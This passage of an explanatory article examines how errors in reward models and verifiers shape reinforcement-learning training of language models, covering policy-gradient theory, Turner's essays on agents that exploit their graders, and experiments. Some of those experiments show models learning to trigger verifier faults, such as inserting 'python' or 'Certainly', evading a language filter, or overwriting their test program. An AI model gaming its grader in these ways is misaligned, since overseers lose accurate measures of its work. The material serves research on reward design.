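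A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller regret, so Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 options. Low scoring did better when the data concentrated on the best option or a nearly best one, and high scoring did better when the data included little on the nearly best options. The counting argument assumes that coverage is unrelated to quality. It is much weaker when developers are looking for outputs better than any in their data, because the best options are then among those that the data cover poorly.

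## Does training by policy gradient seek out overestimated outputs?

The worst-case bound in the previous section assumes an optimizer that compares every score and picks the highest. Policy gradient instead adjusts the probability of outputs the model already produces, so a wrong score on an output the model almost never writes may have no effect for a long time. Shang and colleagues work out which outputs gain probability during training, and therefore which errors matter.

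### How an output gains probability

Their model has one prompt and a finite list of possible outputs. The policy gives each output a number called a logit, which is a sum of the output's fixed features multiplied by adjustable weights. The output's probability is e^logit divided by the sum of e^logit over all outputs. This is called a "linear softmax policy". Training moves the weights in tiny steps along the exact gradient of the average proxy reward. Real training uses a neural network, many prompts and gradients estimated from samples.

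The simplest case is one where no two outputs share any features and every feature vector has length 1. Then

rate of change of y's logit = π(y) × (p(y) − V),

where π(y) is the current probability of output y, p(y) is its proxy reward and V is the policy's current average proxy reward. The bracket is the advantage. A high score therefore raises an output's logit only in proportion to how often the policy already produces that output.

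The five answers from the first section show how much the starting probabilities matter. The proxy gave the poor answer D a 9 and the best answer A an 8. If the model starts with a 20% chance of producing each answer, the average score is 5.2, and D's logit rises faster than A's (0.76 against 0.56 per unit of time). If it instead starts with 60% on A, 1% on D and 13% on each of the others, A's logit initially rises about 40 times as fast as D's. D's probability falls at first, because an output loses probability whenever its logit grows more slowly than the policy's average logit. Training would still converge on D eventually, since D has the highest score, but a developer who stopped early would get a model that mostly produces A.

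When outputs share features, training on one also changes the logits of the others. The full equation adds a term for every other output z, equal to π(z) × (p(z) − V) × the inner product of the two feature vectors. Rewarding one output raises the logits of similar outputs (positive inner product) and lowers those of dissimilar ones (negative inner product).

### Which errors do harm

Shang and colleagues use these equations to sort errors by their effect on the true reward. They call an output mediocre if its true reward is above the policy's initial average but below that of the best output. Their categories have a clear pattern by direction:

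| Error | Direction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A poor output scores higher than the best one | Overestimate | Harmful: training can settle on the poor output |
| A poor output, more probable than the best one, scores above the initial average but below the best | Overestimate | Harmful: training can slow down |
| An output other than the best gets a wrong score below the initial average | Either | Usually benign |
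| An output that is improbable at the start gets a wrong score | Either | Benign for a limited time |
| A mediocre output, more probable than the best one, gets a low score | Underestimate | Can be beneficial: training can speed up |

Errors in scores below the initial average usually do little harm. Under exact-gradient training, the average proxy reward never falls, so an output that starts below the average stays below it, and its own contribution to its logit is always negative. Suppose the average is 0. An output with a true reward of −1 and a score of −0.5 is overestimated, while one with a true reward of 0.5 and the same score is underestimated. Training makes both less likely, and neither error does much harm.

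The exception is the best output. If its score is below the average, training pushes the policy away from the output the designer wants. The same exception applies to an optimizer that picks the highest-scoring output.

### How long an improbable output stays harmless

If training estimates its gradient from samples, an output that never appears in a sample has no direct effect. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on improbable outputs are negligible even with exact gradients, where every output counts. They compare a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on the true reward from the same starting point. Up to time T, the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs differ by at most ε, provided that

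initial probability of all the wrongly scored outputs ≤ 2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest error and B is the length of the longest feature vector.

The guarantee weakens exponentially with training time T. Suppose B = 1, ε = 0.01 and the error is 2, the largest possible for rewards between −1 and 1. For T = 1, the guarantee then requires the wrongly scored outputs to have a combined starting probability of at most one in 2 million. For T = 2, the limit is about one in 50 billion. Shang and colleagues simulate such policies with a step size of 0.1, so T = 2 corresponds to only 20 steps.

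The 10 in the exponent comes from two effects whose factors multiply. First, the probability of the wrongly scored outputs can grow by a factor of up to e^(4B²T). Second, once those outputs have some probability, the two policies receive slightly different gradients, and later training can widen the gap between the policies by a further factor of up to e^(6B²T).

These are worst-case rates, and an isolated error can stay harmless for much longer. If an overestimated output shares no features with the others, only its own tiny probability drives its logit up, and the time it needs to take over is roughly proportional to 1 divided by that probability. Exponential growth requires that training on other outputs also raise its logit. This could happen with a reward model that overrates long answers, since rewarding moderately long answers would also raise the probability of very long ones that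 the model rarely wrote before. A low starting probability therefore protects better against an isolated error in the proxy than against an error that affects a whole family of outputs.

### Stalling near mediocre outputs

An underestimate can help because policy gradient may get stuck even when the reward is perfect. In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best of five outputs has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and starts at 50%, and three poor outputs each have a reward of −1 and share the remaining 45%. The average reward is 0, so the mediocre output's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while the best output's rises at only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The best output initially loses probability because its logit rises more slowly than the average logit, weighted by probability, which rises at 0.135.

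The policy then concentrates on the mediocre output, and progress nearly stops. Once the poor outputs are negligible, the average reward is close to 0.8, so the best output's advantage is only about 0.2, and its update is that advantage multiplied by its small probability. If that probability has fallen to 0.1%, the equation implies that the best output needs about 2,500 units of time to reach 50%, or 25,000 steps at the simulation's step size.

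Scoring the mediocre output at −1, an underestimate of 1.8, keeps the policy from getting stuck on it. The average score drops to −0.9 and only the best output has a positive advantage, so its probability rises from the start. Low reward variance, a known cause of slow training, doesn't explain this difference, because the variance starts at 0.82 with the correct rewards and only 0.19 with the faulty ones. With the correct rewards, the variance collapses later, when nearly every output the policy produces is the mediocre one.

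Shang and colleagues prove a general version for outputs that share no features. With the correct reward, the time needed to get close to the best output's reward grows at least as fast as q^(−14/13), where q is the best output's starting probability. If the proxy gives the mediocre output the lowest score, the time grows no faster than q^(−1), so the gap between the two times grows without limit as q shrinks.

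The two exponents are close, however, so the ratio between these bounds grows only as q^(−1/13). Multiplying it by ten requires a q ten trillion times smaller. The theorem's assumptions are also narrow. With the simulation's rewards, they require q to be below about one in a million and the poor outputs to start with a combined probability between 4% and 8%. The stall still occurs well outside these conditions, in simulations that start the best output at 5%, 10% or 15%, although it is shorter when that starting probability is higher. It also occurs when the simulation estimates gradients from samples.

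Similarity between outputs can reverse the result. In another simulation, the best and mediocre outputs again start at 5% and 50%, but their feature vectors point partly in the same direction (their inner product is 1.06). At the start, the mediocre output adds 0.42 to the rate at which the best output's logit rises, and the best output itself adds 0.11. Rewarding the mediocre output now helps the best one, and training succeeds. With an inner product of −1.06, the mediocre output subtracts 0.42 instead, and the stall gets worse. Shang and colleagues prove that, for some starting policies with a negative inner product, training on the correct reward never reaches the best output.

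They also prove that if the two outputs are similar enough, underestimating the mediocre one can permanently keep the policy away from the best one. By the same reasoning, a moderately high score for a poor output that closely resembles the best one can help. This seriously limits the advice to underrate mediocre outputs, because a nearly correct proof or program often has much in common with a correct one.

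### Should partly correct answers earn partial credit?

Developers face this choice when a task has several requirements. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if it satisfies two constraints and 0 otherwise. A reward of half a point for satisfying only one is then an overestimate. If the model satisfies only one constraint far more often than both, training may stall on answers that earn half a point.

Shang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same two constraints to each. In one dataset, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. They trained the model with group relative policy optimization, giving either half a point for each constraint satisfied or one point only for satisfying both.

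When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing rewards could lead it to learn both. When it initially satisfied the constraints about equally often, both schemes tended to work. Two other small models gave similar results.

But in the setting where all-or-nothing rewards beat partial credit, they succeeded in only about half of the runs. In the rest, the model learned neither constraint. If every sampled answer to a prompt scores 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt, so success depends on the model producing enough fully correct answers by chance. With some other pairs of constraints, the model quickly learned both under partial credit, even though one was much easier at the start. All-or-nothing rewards failed in some of those cases. Shang and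 colleagues also point to work in which the model almost never produced a fully correct answer at first, and developers did better by starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing rewards later.

If an answer that satisfies one constraint is worth half a point to the designer, then partial credit is accurate and the all-or-nothing scheme underestimates such answers. The training runs would be identical whichever scheme matches the designer's values. In the theory, too, the harm from overrating a poor output and the benefit from underrating a mediocre one are the same result with the proxy and the true reward swapped.

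### One reward model, four starting policies

The same group's experiments with learned reward models show how much the starting policy matters. To test measures of reward-model quality that make allowance for harmless errors, they trained four small language models against each of 13 open reward models. A GPT model then compared the answers of each trained model with those of its original version. Twelve of the reward models improved all four language models. The other, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, gave very different results depending on where training started:

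| Language model | Win rate after training with InternLM2 | Win rates with the other 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 70% | 65–77% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 63% | 59–66% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 19% | 92–97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1% | 70–76% |

Each win rate comes from a single training run, but a second measure gives the same result for two of the models. Shang and colleagues used a separate reward model to stand in for the true reward and averaged three runs. By that measure, training with InternLM2 improved OLMo more than training with any other reward model, but it left Qwen worse than before. The simplest explanation is that InternLM2 badly overrates some outputs that two of the four models were likely to reach and the other two were not. This is an inference, because the experiments don't identify those outputs. The experiments show that policy gradient can run into a ruinous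 error within two passes over about 10,000 prompts, which is far from an exhaustive search.

### Does a trained policy look for its grader's mistakes?

So far the optimizer has been the training algorithm, but the trained policy may also search, for example by considering several plans and carrying out the one it rates highest. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argues in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) that developers could avoid building policies that search for ways to fool a grader.

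He illustrates the argument with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. A child who cares only about what his mother would judge to be hard work has a reason to look for ways to deceive her, while a child who cares about working hard does not. The second child may still misjudge a plan, but he gains nothing by finding one that only looks good. On this view, an agent that aims for high evaluations is in trouble because it deliberately looks for its grader's largest overestimates. An agent that evaluates every possible plan and picks the top one is also in trouble.

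In a related essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce an agent of the first kind. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. Turner thinks policies trained by policy gradient will generally not become reward optimizers, because reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and the policy doesn't need to represent the reward or want it. A note he added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which don't plan with a learned model of the environment.

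Some readers of the first essay objected that planning may be too useful to give up, in which case developers still need a safe way to search for high-scoring plans. TurnTrout replied that he objected only to making high evaluations the goal of planning, not to planning itself. Another objection was that a system that searches for the best-scoring plan would outcompete one that doesn't. He thought the opposite, because a system that considers every plan must also defend its judgement against the most misleading ones, and he said he rarely considers more than three plans himself.

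Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, raised the stronger objection that even limited search finds dangerous ideas often enough to matter across a whole society. People don't set out to deceive themselves, yet they fall for scams and cults, and some destructive ideologies began as honest attempts to answer hard questions. An AI system as capable as a society might have to search just as much, perhaps in unfamiliar territory where such ideas are more common. Turner accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had thought, but maintained that looking for them on purpose is much worse than coming across them.

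One commenter proposed using a softmax instead of always choosing the top-rated plan, so that higher-rated plans are more likely to be chosen but the highest isn't chosen every time. The best policy under a KL penalty has this form. Another commenter replied that a softmax makes little difference when one option's estimated value is far above the rest, because it then picks that option almost every time. It would do the same for an option whose value was overestimated by a large enough amount.

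The exchange was conceptual, and neither side measured how often a trained policy searches for grader errors. Turner's distinction is still useful, because a policy can exploit a faulty grader without aiming to. If a coding model sometimes writes programs that pass the tests by recognizing the inputs and printing the expected answers, policy gradient will make such programs more common whatever the model's goals. But his argument is weaker for language models than for an agent that starts training with no prior information about rewards. A language model's pretraining text usually discusses rewards and graders, so its early attempts in reinforcement learning may already include reasoning about how to satisfy the grader, and training can reinforce that reasoning.

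### How widely the optimizer searches

The worst-case bound and the theory of policy gradient are compatible because they describe searches of different widths. Let S be the set of options that an optimizer actually considers. If it picks the highest score in S, then

regret = [r(best) − r(best in S)] + [r(best in S) − r(chosen)].

The first bracket is the regret from leaving good options out of the search. The worst-case bound applies to the second bracket, but only overestimates inside S count. With the five answers, a search that leaves out only D returns A, with no regret. A search that leaves out both A and D returns C, which is worth 5. The regret of 3 is 1 from missing A plus 2 from choosing C over B. Narrowing the search can exclude overestimated options, but it may also exclude the best one.

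An exhaustive search scores every output and best-of-N scores N samples, but the range of outputs that policy gradient explores has no sharp boundary. Early in training, it responds mainly to outputs that the starting model already produces fairly often, and the range widens as the outputs' probabilities change. It also may not reach the highest score within that range, since it can stall on a probable output with a lower score. Stalling delays the discovery of both excellent and badly overestimated outputs, so whether it helps depends on which kind has the highest score.

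A trained policy that searches by drafting and comparing many plans before answering can reach outputs that its starting version would almost never have written. A low starting probability then no longer offers much protection against overestimated outputs.

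## What do experiments with faulty verifiers show?

Researchers can study the two kinds of error separately by making an accurate verifier accept some wrong answers or reject some right ones. The effect is easiest to calculate without training, when a program draws answers from a model until the verifier accepts one.

### Drawing answers until one passes

Let c be the chance that the model's answer is correct, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. On each draw,

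chance of acceptance = c × (1 − FNR) + (1 − c) × FPR.

The first term is the chance of drawing a correct answer that passes, and the second is the chance of drawing an incorrect answer that passes. The share of accepted answers that are correct is the first term divided by the sum of the two. The average number of draws is 1 divided by that sum.

Suppose the model is right 20% of the time. A verifier with 10% false positives and no false negatives accepts 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% of draws. The program needs about 3.6 draws on average to get an accepted answer, and 0.2/0.28 = 71% of accepted answers are correct. A verifier with 10% false negatives and no false positives accepts 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of draws, so the program needs about 5.6 draws on average, but every accepted answer is correct.

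| Verifier | Draws accepted | Accepted answers that are correct | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 20% | 100% | 5.0 |
| 10% false positives | 28% | 71% | 3.6 |
| 50% false positives | 60% | 33% | 1.7 |
| 10% false negatives | 18% | 100% | 5.6 |
| 50% false negatives | 10% | 100% | 10.0 |

Because four fifths of the answers are wrong, a 10% false positive rate produces a mistaken verdict on 8% of all draws, while a 10% false negative rate does so on only 2%. But the two kinds of error have different effects even when they produce the same number of mistakes. A 40% false negative rate also produces a mistaken verdict on 8% of draws, but it requires 8.3 draws on average and does not reduce accuracy.

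The difference between the two 10% verifiers grows with the number of draws. Suppose the program stops after a fixed number of draws and returns a rejected answer if none has passed. With two draws, both verifiers give an accuracy of 34%. With five, the verifier with false negatives gives 64% and the one with false positives gives 58%. With twenty, they give 98% and 71%, and further draws cannot raise the 71%.

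Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied resampling code until it passes its unit tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, summarizes their result as showing that false positives limit accuracy no matter how much compute is used.

The ceiling is lowest on hard questions. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by (1 − FNR)/FPR, which is 10 for the verifier with 10% false positives. When 20% of answers are correct, the odds rise from 1:4 to 2.5:1. When only 1% are correct, they rise from 1:99 to about 1:10, so 9% of accepted answers are correct. If the verifier instead had 10% false negatives and no false positives, the average number of draws needed to accept a correct answer to the same question would rise from 100 to 111.

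Some verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and the developer chooses the score that counts as a pass. A stricter threshold accepts fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold varies. With unlimited draws, a developer can use the strictest threshold, so the achievable accuracy depends on the ratio of the two shares where both are close to zero. If that ratio levels off at 10, accuracy on the example question can't exceed 71%, however well the verifier performs at looser thresholds. Measurements with few draws test only those looser thresholds. According to Gupta and Joshi, Dorner and colleagues prove a limit of this kind and conclude that such measurements cannot predict it.

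### Which way real verifiers err

Rule-based answer checkers are close to the favourable case. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, at least 99% of the mathematics answers these checkers accept are correct, but the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. They reject 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions, because those answers can take more forms.

Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The false negative rate would also depend on how many correct answers the checker had accepted. Much of the problem comes from how developers configure the checker. In another audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the answer key. The audit also found a rule that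 produced false positives in one checker, which accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

Unit tests err the other way, by passing wrong programs. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, about 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) points out that an added test can lower the false positive rate but never raise it, though it can also make correct programs fail. On one problem, generated tests caught 26 wrong programs and rejected three that had earlier passed as correct. A test with a very large input can also make a correct program run out of time. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference solution.

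Language models acting as judges err mostly by accepting incorrect answers, and superficial features can sway them. Single symbols or stock openings such as "Let's solve this step by step" produced average false positive rates from 6% for OpenAI's o1 to 81% for Llama-3-70B, both models from 2024. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which accepted only 2% of incorrect answers in one test but rejected 39% of correct ones.

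A verifier's error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers and how hard the problems are. One judge without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong models, whose mistakes are harder to spot. It rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Error rates that developers measure before training may therefore be out of date by the time training ends.

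### Random errors and Youden's index

Many experiments on training add errors at random, so that every incorrect answer has the same chance of passing and every correct answer has the same chance of failing. A single number then describes much of the effect. Youden's index is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR,

or the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that ignores correctness has a J of 0. A negative J means that the verifier accepts incorrect answers more often than correct ones. The error rates on MATH-500 given earlier work out to a J of 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

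*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) shows that a faulty judge multiplies real differences between models by J. If one model is right 30% of the time and another 50%, a judge with J = 0.5 reports a gap of 10 points instead of 20. The same factor appears in training, where a correct answer receives an average score of 1 − FNR and an incorrect one receives FPR, a difference of J. Cai and colleagues write the average score as J × true reward + FPR. Subtracting the average score of the sampled answers removes the constant FPR and leaves the true advantage multiplied by J. To this extent, only the sum of the two error rates matters, not the direction of the errors.

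Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens under group relative policy optimization, which also divides by the standard deviation of the scores. In their simplest model, where each answer is just correct or incorrect,

rate of change of c = η × J × c²(1 − c)² / s,

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the scores. If J is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100%, and errors affect only the speed. If J is zero, nothing systematic happens, and if J is negative, accuracy falls to zero. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with random errors added to the verdicts, accuracy on new problems rose for positive J and fell for negative J.

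Direction comes back in through s. The share of answers that pass is FPR + J × c, and s is smallest when nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail. Take two verifiers with J = 0.3, one with 70% false positives and the other with 70% false negatives. When the model is right 10% of the time, 73% of its answers pass the first verifier and 3% pass the second. The values of s are 0.44 and 0.17, so the model learns 2.6 times as fast with the false negatives. At an accuracy of 90% the figures swap, and it learns 2.6 times as fast with the false positives. (The equation assumes that the algorithm averages over very many answers. With groups of eight, the same reasoning gives a ratio of about 1.3, because a group in which no answer passes teaches the model nothing.)

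False positives should therefore slow learning more on tasks the model usually fails, and false negatives more on tasks it has almost mastered. The available experiment fits the first prediction. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model reached 16.0% accuracy when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. Most answers are wrong at such low accuracies, so false positives should do more harm. But the gap is only 1.4 points, and it can't support a general rule that false positives are worse at equal J.

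Training often tolerates many random errors. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though 40% of the questions had reversed rewards; it reached 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. This prediction also assumes unlimited training without a KL penalty. In experiments with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes over the data, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

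### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A model can't exploit random errors, because no way of writing an answer makes an error in its favor more likely. But real checkers tend to make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors systematic and compares them with random ones under controlled conditions.

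The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The correct answer can always be computed, so the experimenters could add faults to an exact checker and still measure true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of group relative policy optimization, using 64 new questions per step and four answers to each. The table gives accuracy on another 500 questions.

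| Fault in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack that mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
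| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

According to Egashira and colleagues, random errors and systematic false negatives make accuracy rise more slowly but end up at a similar level. This fits Qwen well, but OLMo finished as much as 13.5 points below clean training, though longer training might have closed the gap. At equal J, random false positives lowered Qwen's accuracy slightly more than random false negatives did, while for OLMo the false negatives lowered it much more. The equation above predicts that false negatives slow the last stage of learning, which fits OLMo, but Qwen had also reached that stage, with accuracy above 80%.

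Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models could avoid them. When the verifier rejected answers with a particular formula mark, the model stopped using the mark and then learned from normal rewards. Models can learn to trigger systematic false positives in the same way. After about 50 steps with the verifier that accepted near misses, almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass. Every answer in a group then had the same score, so learning stopped well below the accuracy that clean rewards produced.

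The two keywords had very different effects. With "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word but still calculated, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote a program, which it could not run, and then made up the output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it reported −033.054. Rewarding "python" had reinforced a whole method of answering that was nearly always wrong.

To find out which triggers are dangerous, the experimenters measured each trigger's conditional advantage. They scored the untrained model's answers with the exact checker, calculated each answer's advantage and averaged it over the answers that contained the trigger. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are better than average. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

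| Trigger | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse. With "reason step by", for example, the model came to repeat its instructions over and over. Phrases associated with right answers led to a plateau even if they were rarer, because training on correct answers made them more common. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers disappeared, and the model learned almost normally.

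Rare triggers can be harmless because policy gradient is slow to reinforce rare outputs. Meanwhile, the model gets better at the task, which raises the average score and shrinks the trigger's advantage. A common trigger can come to dominate the model's outputs before this happens.

Youden's index (J) at the start of training does not predict these outcomes. Suppose a verifier's only mistake is to accept wrong answers that contain a trigger, and 5% of wrong answers contain it. J is then 0.95, and the random-error theory predicts nearly perfect learning. If the model learns to use the trigger in every answer, the false positive rate rises to 100% and J falls to 0. Egashira and colleagues also found a case where fewer errors did more damage. When they halved the range of accepted near misses by accepting only those on one side of the correct answer, accuracy was lower than with the full range,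 especially for OLMo, probably because the change pushed the model towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

Models learn to exploit a trigger only if it earns reward reliably enough. When "python" earned a false positive 80% of the time instead of always, training was slow but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the models no longer exploited it. The model also has to produce the trigger during training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect. The same model did worse than the others when the verifier accepted near misses. It could already produce many of them, and its accuracy fell during training unless the permitted error was as small as 0.01%.

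Occasional use of an accurate verifier helps. Using the exact checker on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. The answers usually still contained the triggers, alongside correct reasoning.

The most extreme case of false negatives was a verifier that rejected every answer in English, including correct ones. Its false negative rate was close to 100% at the start, yet both models learned the task. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. In this experiment the true reward is getting the number right, so the effect counts as a delay. For a user who wanted an English explanation, the false negatives would have caused a new fault in the model's behaviour. Recovery also depended on the model having some way to get a correct answer accepted. As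 Egashira and colleagues note, a verifier that rejects everything in a whole subject area gives the model nothing to learn from in that area.

These results come from one arithmetic task with faults that the experimenters designed. The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. Real verifiers may have many faults at once, and a model may find several of them or none.

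### False positives in real test suites

Zhang's experiment used the existing faults in a real test suite. MBPP is a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+ adds about a hundred generated tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the problems for 400 steps, using either the original tests or only the extra tests as the reward. Each version ran with five random seeds, and everything else was the same. Zhang chose the main comparison and the criterion for a meaningful difference before running the experiment.

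The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 problems that neither version had trained on, the model trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The model also did not learn to exploit the weak tests. Throughout training, about 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

Zhang interprets the weak tests as rewarding mistakes the model was already making, not teaching it new ones. Samples from the untrained models contained the same kinds of wrong output. In the largest group of persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs differed, so the model had not settled on one trick. The false positives could still have steered training. In 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to false positives.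 In most other groups, correct programs earned the same reward as the false positives, so the score did not favour the wrong programs.

False positives were concentrated on a few problems. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and flagged problems where some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 46% of rewarded programs on the flagged problems were false positives, compared with 2% on the rest. Hand-written rules showed that only about half of the false positives were incorrect programs. For the others, the extra tests were often at fault, so the hardened suite also had false negatives.

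This is good evidence that false positives don't always grow under training, but weaker evidence that they do no harm. Training improved performance on the held-out MBPP problems by only 2.3 to 2.9 points with either set of tests, so there was little improvement for a bad reward to undo. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a difference of 1.5 points as acceptable, which is more than half of that improvement.

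Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and again found no growth in false positives. Runs of 800 steps gave the same result, though for one of the two models Zhang would probably have missed a rise of four points. All three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks, where a model has more ways to pass a test without solving the problem.

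Models have also collapsed when trained against other real verifiers. In training runs that Gupta and Joshi review, one model was trained against a judge that stock openings could fool, and 94% of its outputs came to consist of the words "Thought Process:". Against another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Training that judge further on inputs known to fool it prevented the collapses, but a new search still found inputs that it wrongly accepted.

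Models do not always learn to exploit a loophole that is available to them. In a task where models could overwrite the program that tested them, only two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the outcome depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. They also warn that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and none examined training on long tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

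### What repairing false negatives gains

Xu and colleagues found that correcting false negatives raised final accuracy as well as speeding up learning, which suggests that false negatives do more than delay learning. They sent answers that a rule-based checker had rejected to a small language model, TinyV, which could overturn the rejection. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5% and made each training step 6% longer. TinyV can only add acceptances, so it may also have introduced false positives, but the study doesn't report how many.

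Cai and colleagues correct the training update instead of the verdict. Their preferred method needs only the false negative rate (FNR). It weights accepted answers by FNR and rejected answers by FNR − 1. The average weight is (1 − FNR) × FNR + FNR × (FNR − 1) = 0 for a correct answer and −J for an incorrect one, where J is 1 minus the false positive and false negative rates. So on average, the model learns only by making incorrect answers less likely, and it moves in the same direction as it would with accurate rewards. To estimate the false negative rate during training, the method sends a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model.

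Gupta and Joshi report that this correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the experimenters made the verifier reject certain answer formats. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues' methods improved on the uncorrected rule-based reward by 1.2 to 2.8 points. The derivation assumes that errors occur at random among correct answers and among incorrect answers, and nobody has tested it against false positives that a model learns to trigger.

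Repairing the false negatives of a real mathematics checker gained 2.6 points, while removing the false positives of a real test suite gained 0.2. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so these results don't show which error is worse in general. They do show that false negatives can do more harm in an ordinary training run, where time is limited and the model hasn't found a way to exploit the verifier.

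## When is underestimation the more costly error?

In most of the examples so far, choosing an option did not change its score. But many systems learn from what they choose, as a firm does when it sees how a funded project turns out. Such a system tends to correct an overestimate, because it tries the option and finds out what it is worth. An underestimate can last, because the system stops trying the option and so learns nothing more about it.

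Suppose one option is worth 0.5 a round and another 0.6. A chooser tries each once and from then on takes whichever has the higher average reading. For simplicity, only the first reading of each option can be wrong.

If the chooser first measures the better option at 0.4 and the worse one at 0.5, it takes the worse option in every later round. Neither average ever changes, so the chooser loses 0.1 a round, or 100 over 1,000 rounds.

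If the worse option's first reading is 0.9 and the better one's is 0.6, the chooser also starts with the worse option. But each new reading of 0.5 lowers its average, first to 0.7, then to 0.63 and then to 0.6. The two options are then tied, and after at most one more try the chooser switches to the better option for good. It has lost 0.3 or 0.4 in total, whereas in a single choice it would have lost 0.1 from either error.

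Noise in later readings can lead a stuck chooser to try the better option again. This happens if the worse option's average drops below 0.4, which has about a 20% chance of occurring at some point if the errors in all that option's readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1.

With many options, an underestimate takes much longer to become the worse error. In the earlier example with 101 evenly spaced options, an overestimate that put a random option first led to an average loss of 0.5 per round, and an underestimate that put a random option last led to an average loss of about 0.0001. If the chooser needs ten rounds to correct the overestimate, it loses 5 in total, and the underestimate takes about 50,000 rounds to cause the same loss. That many rounds would take a firm choosing projects a very long time, but a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day gets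 through them in less than a day.

### The hot stove effect

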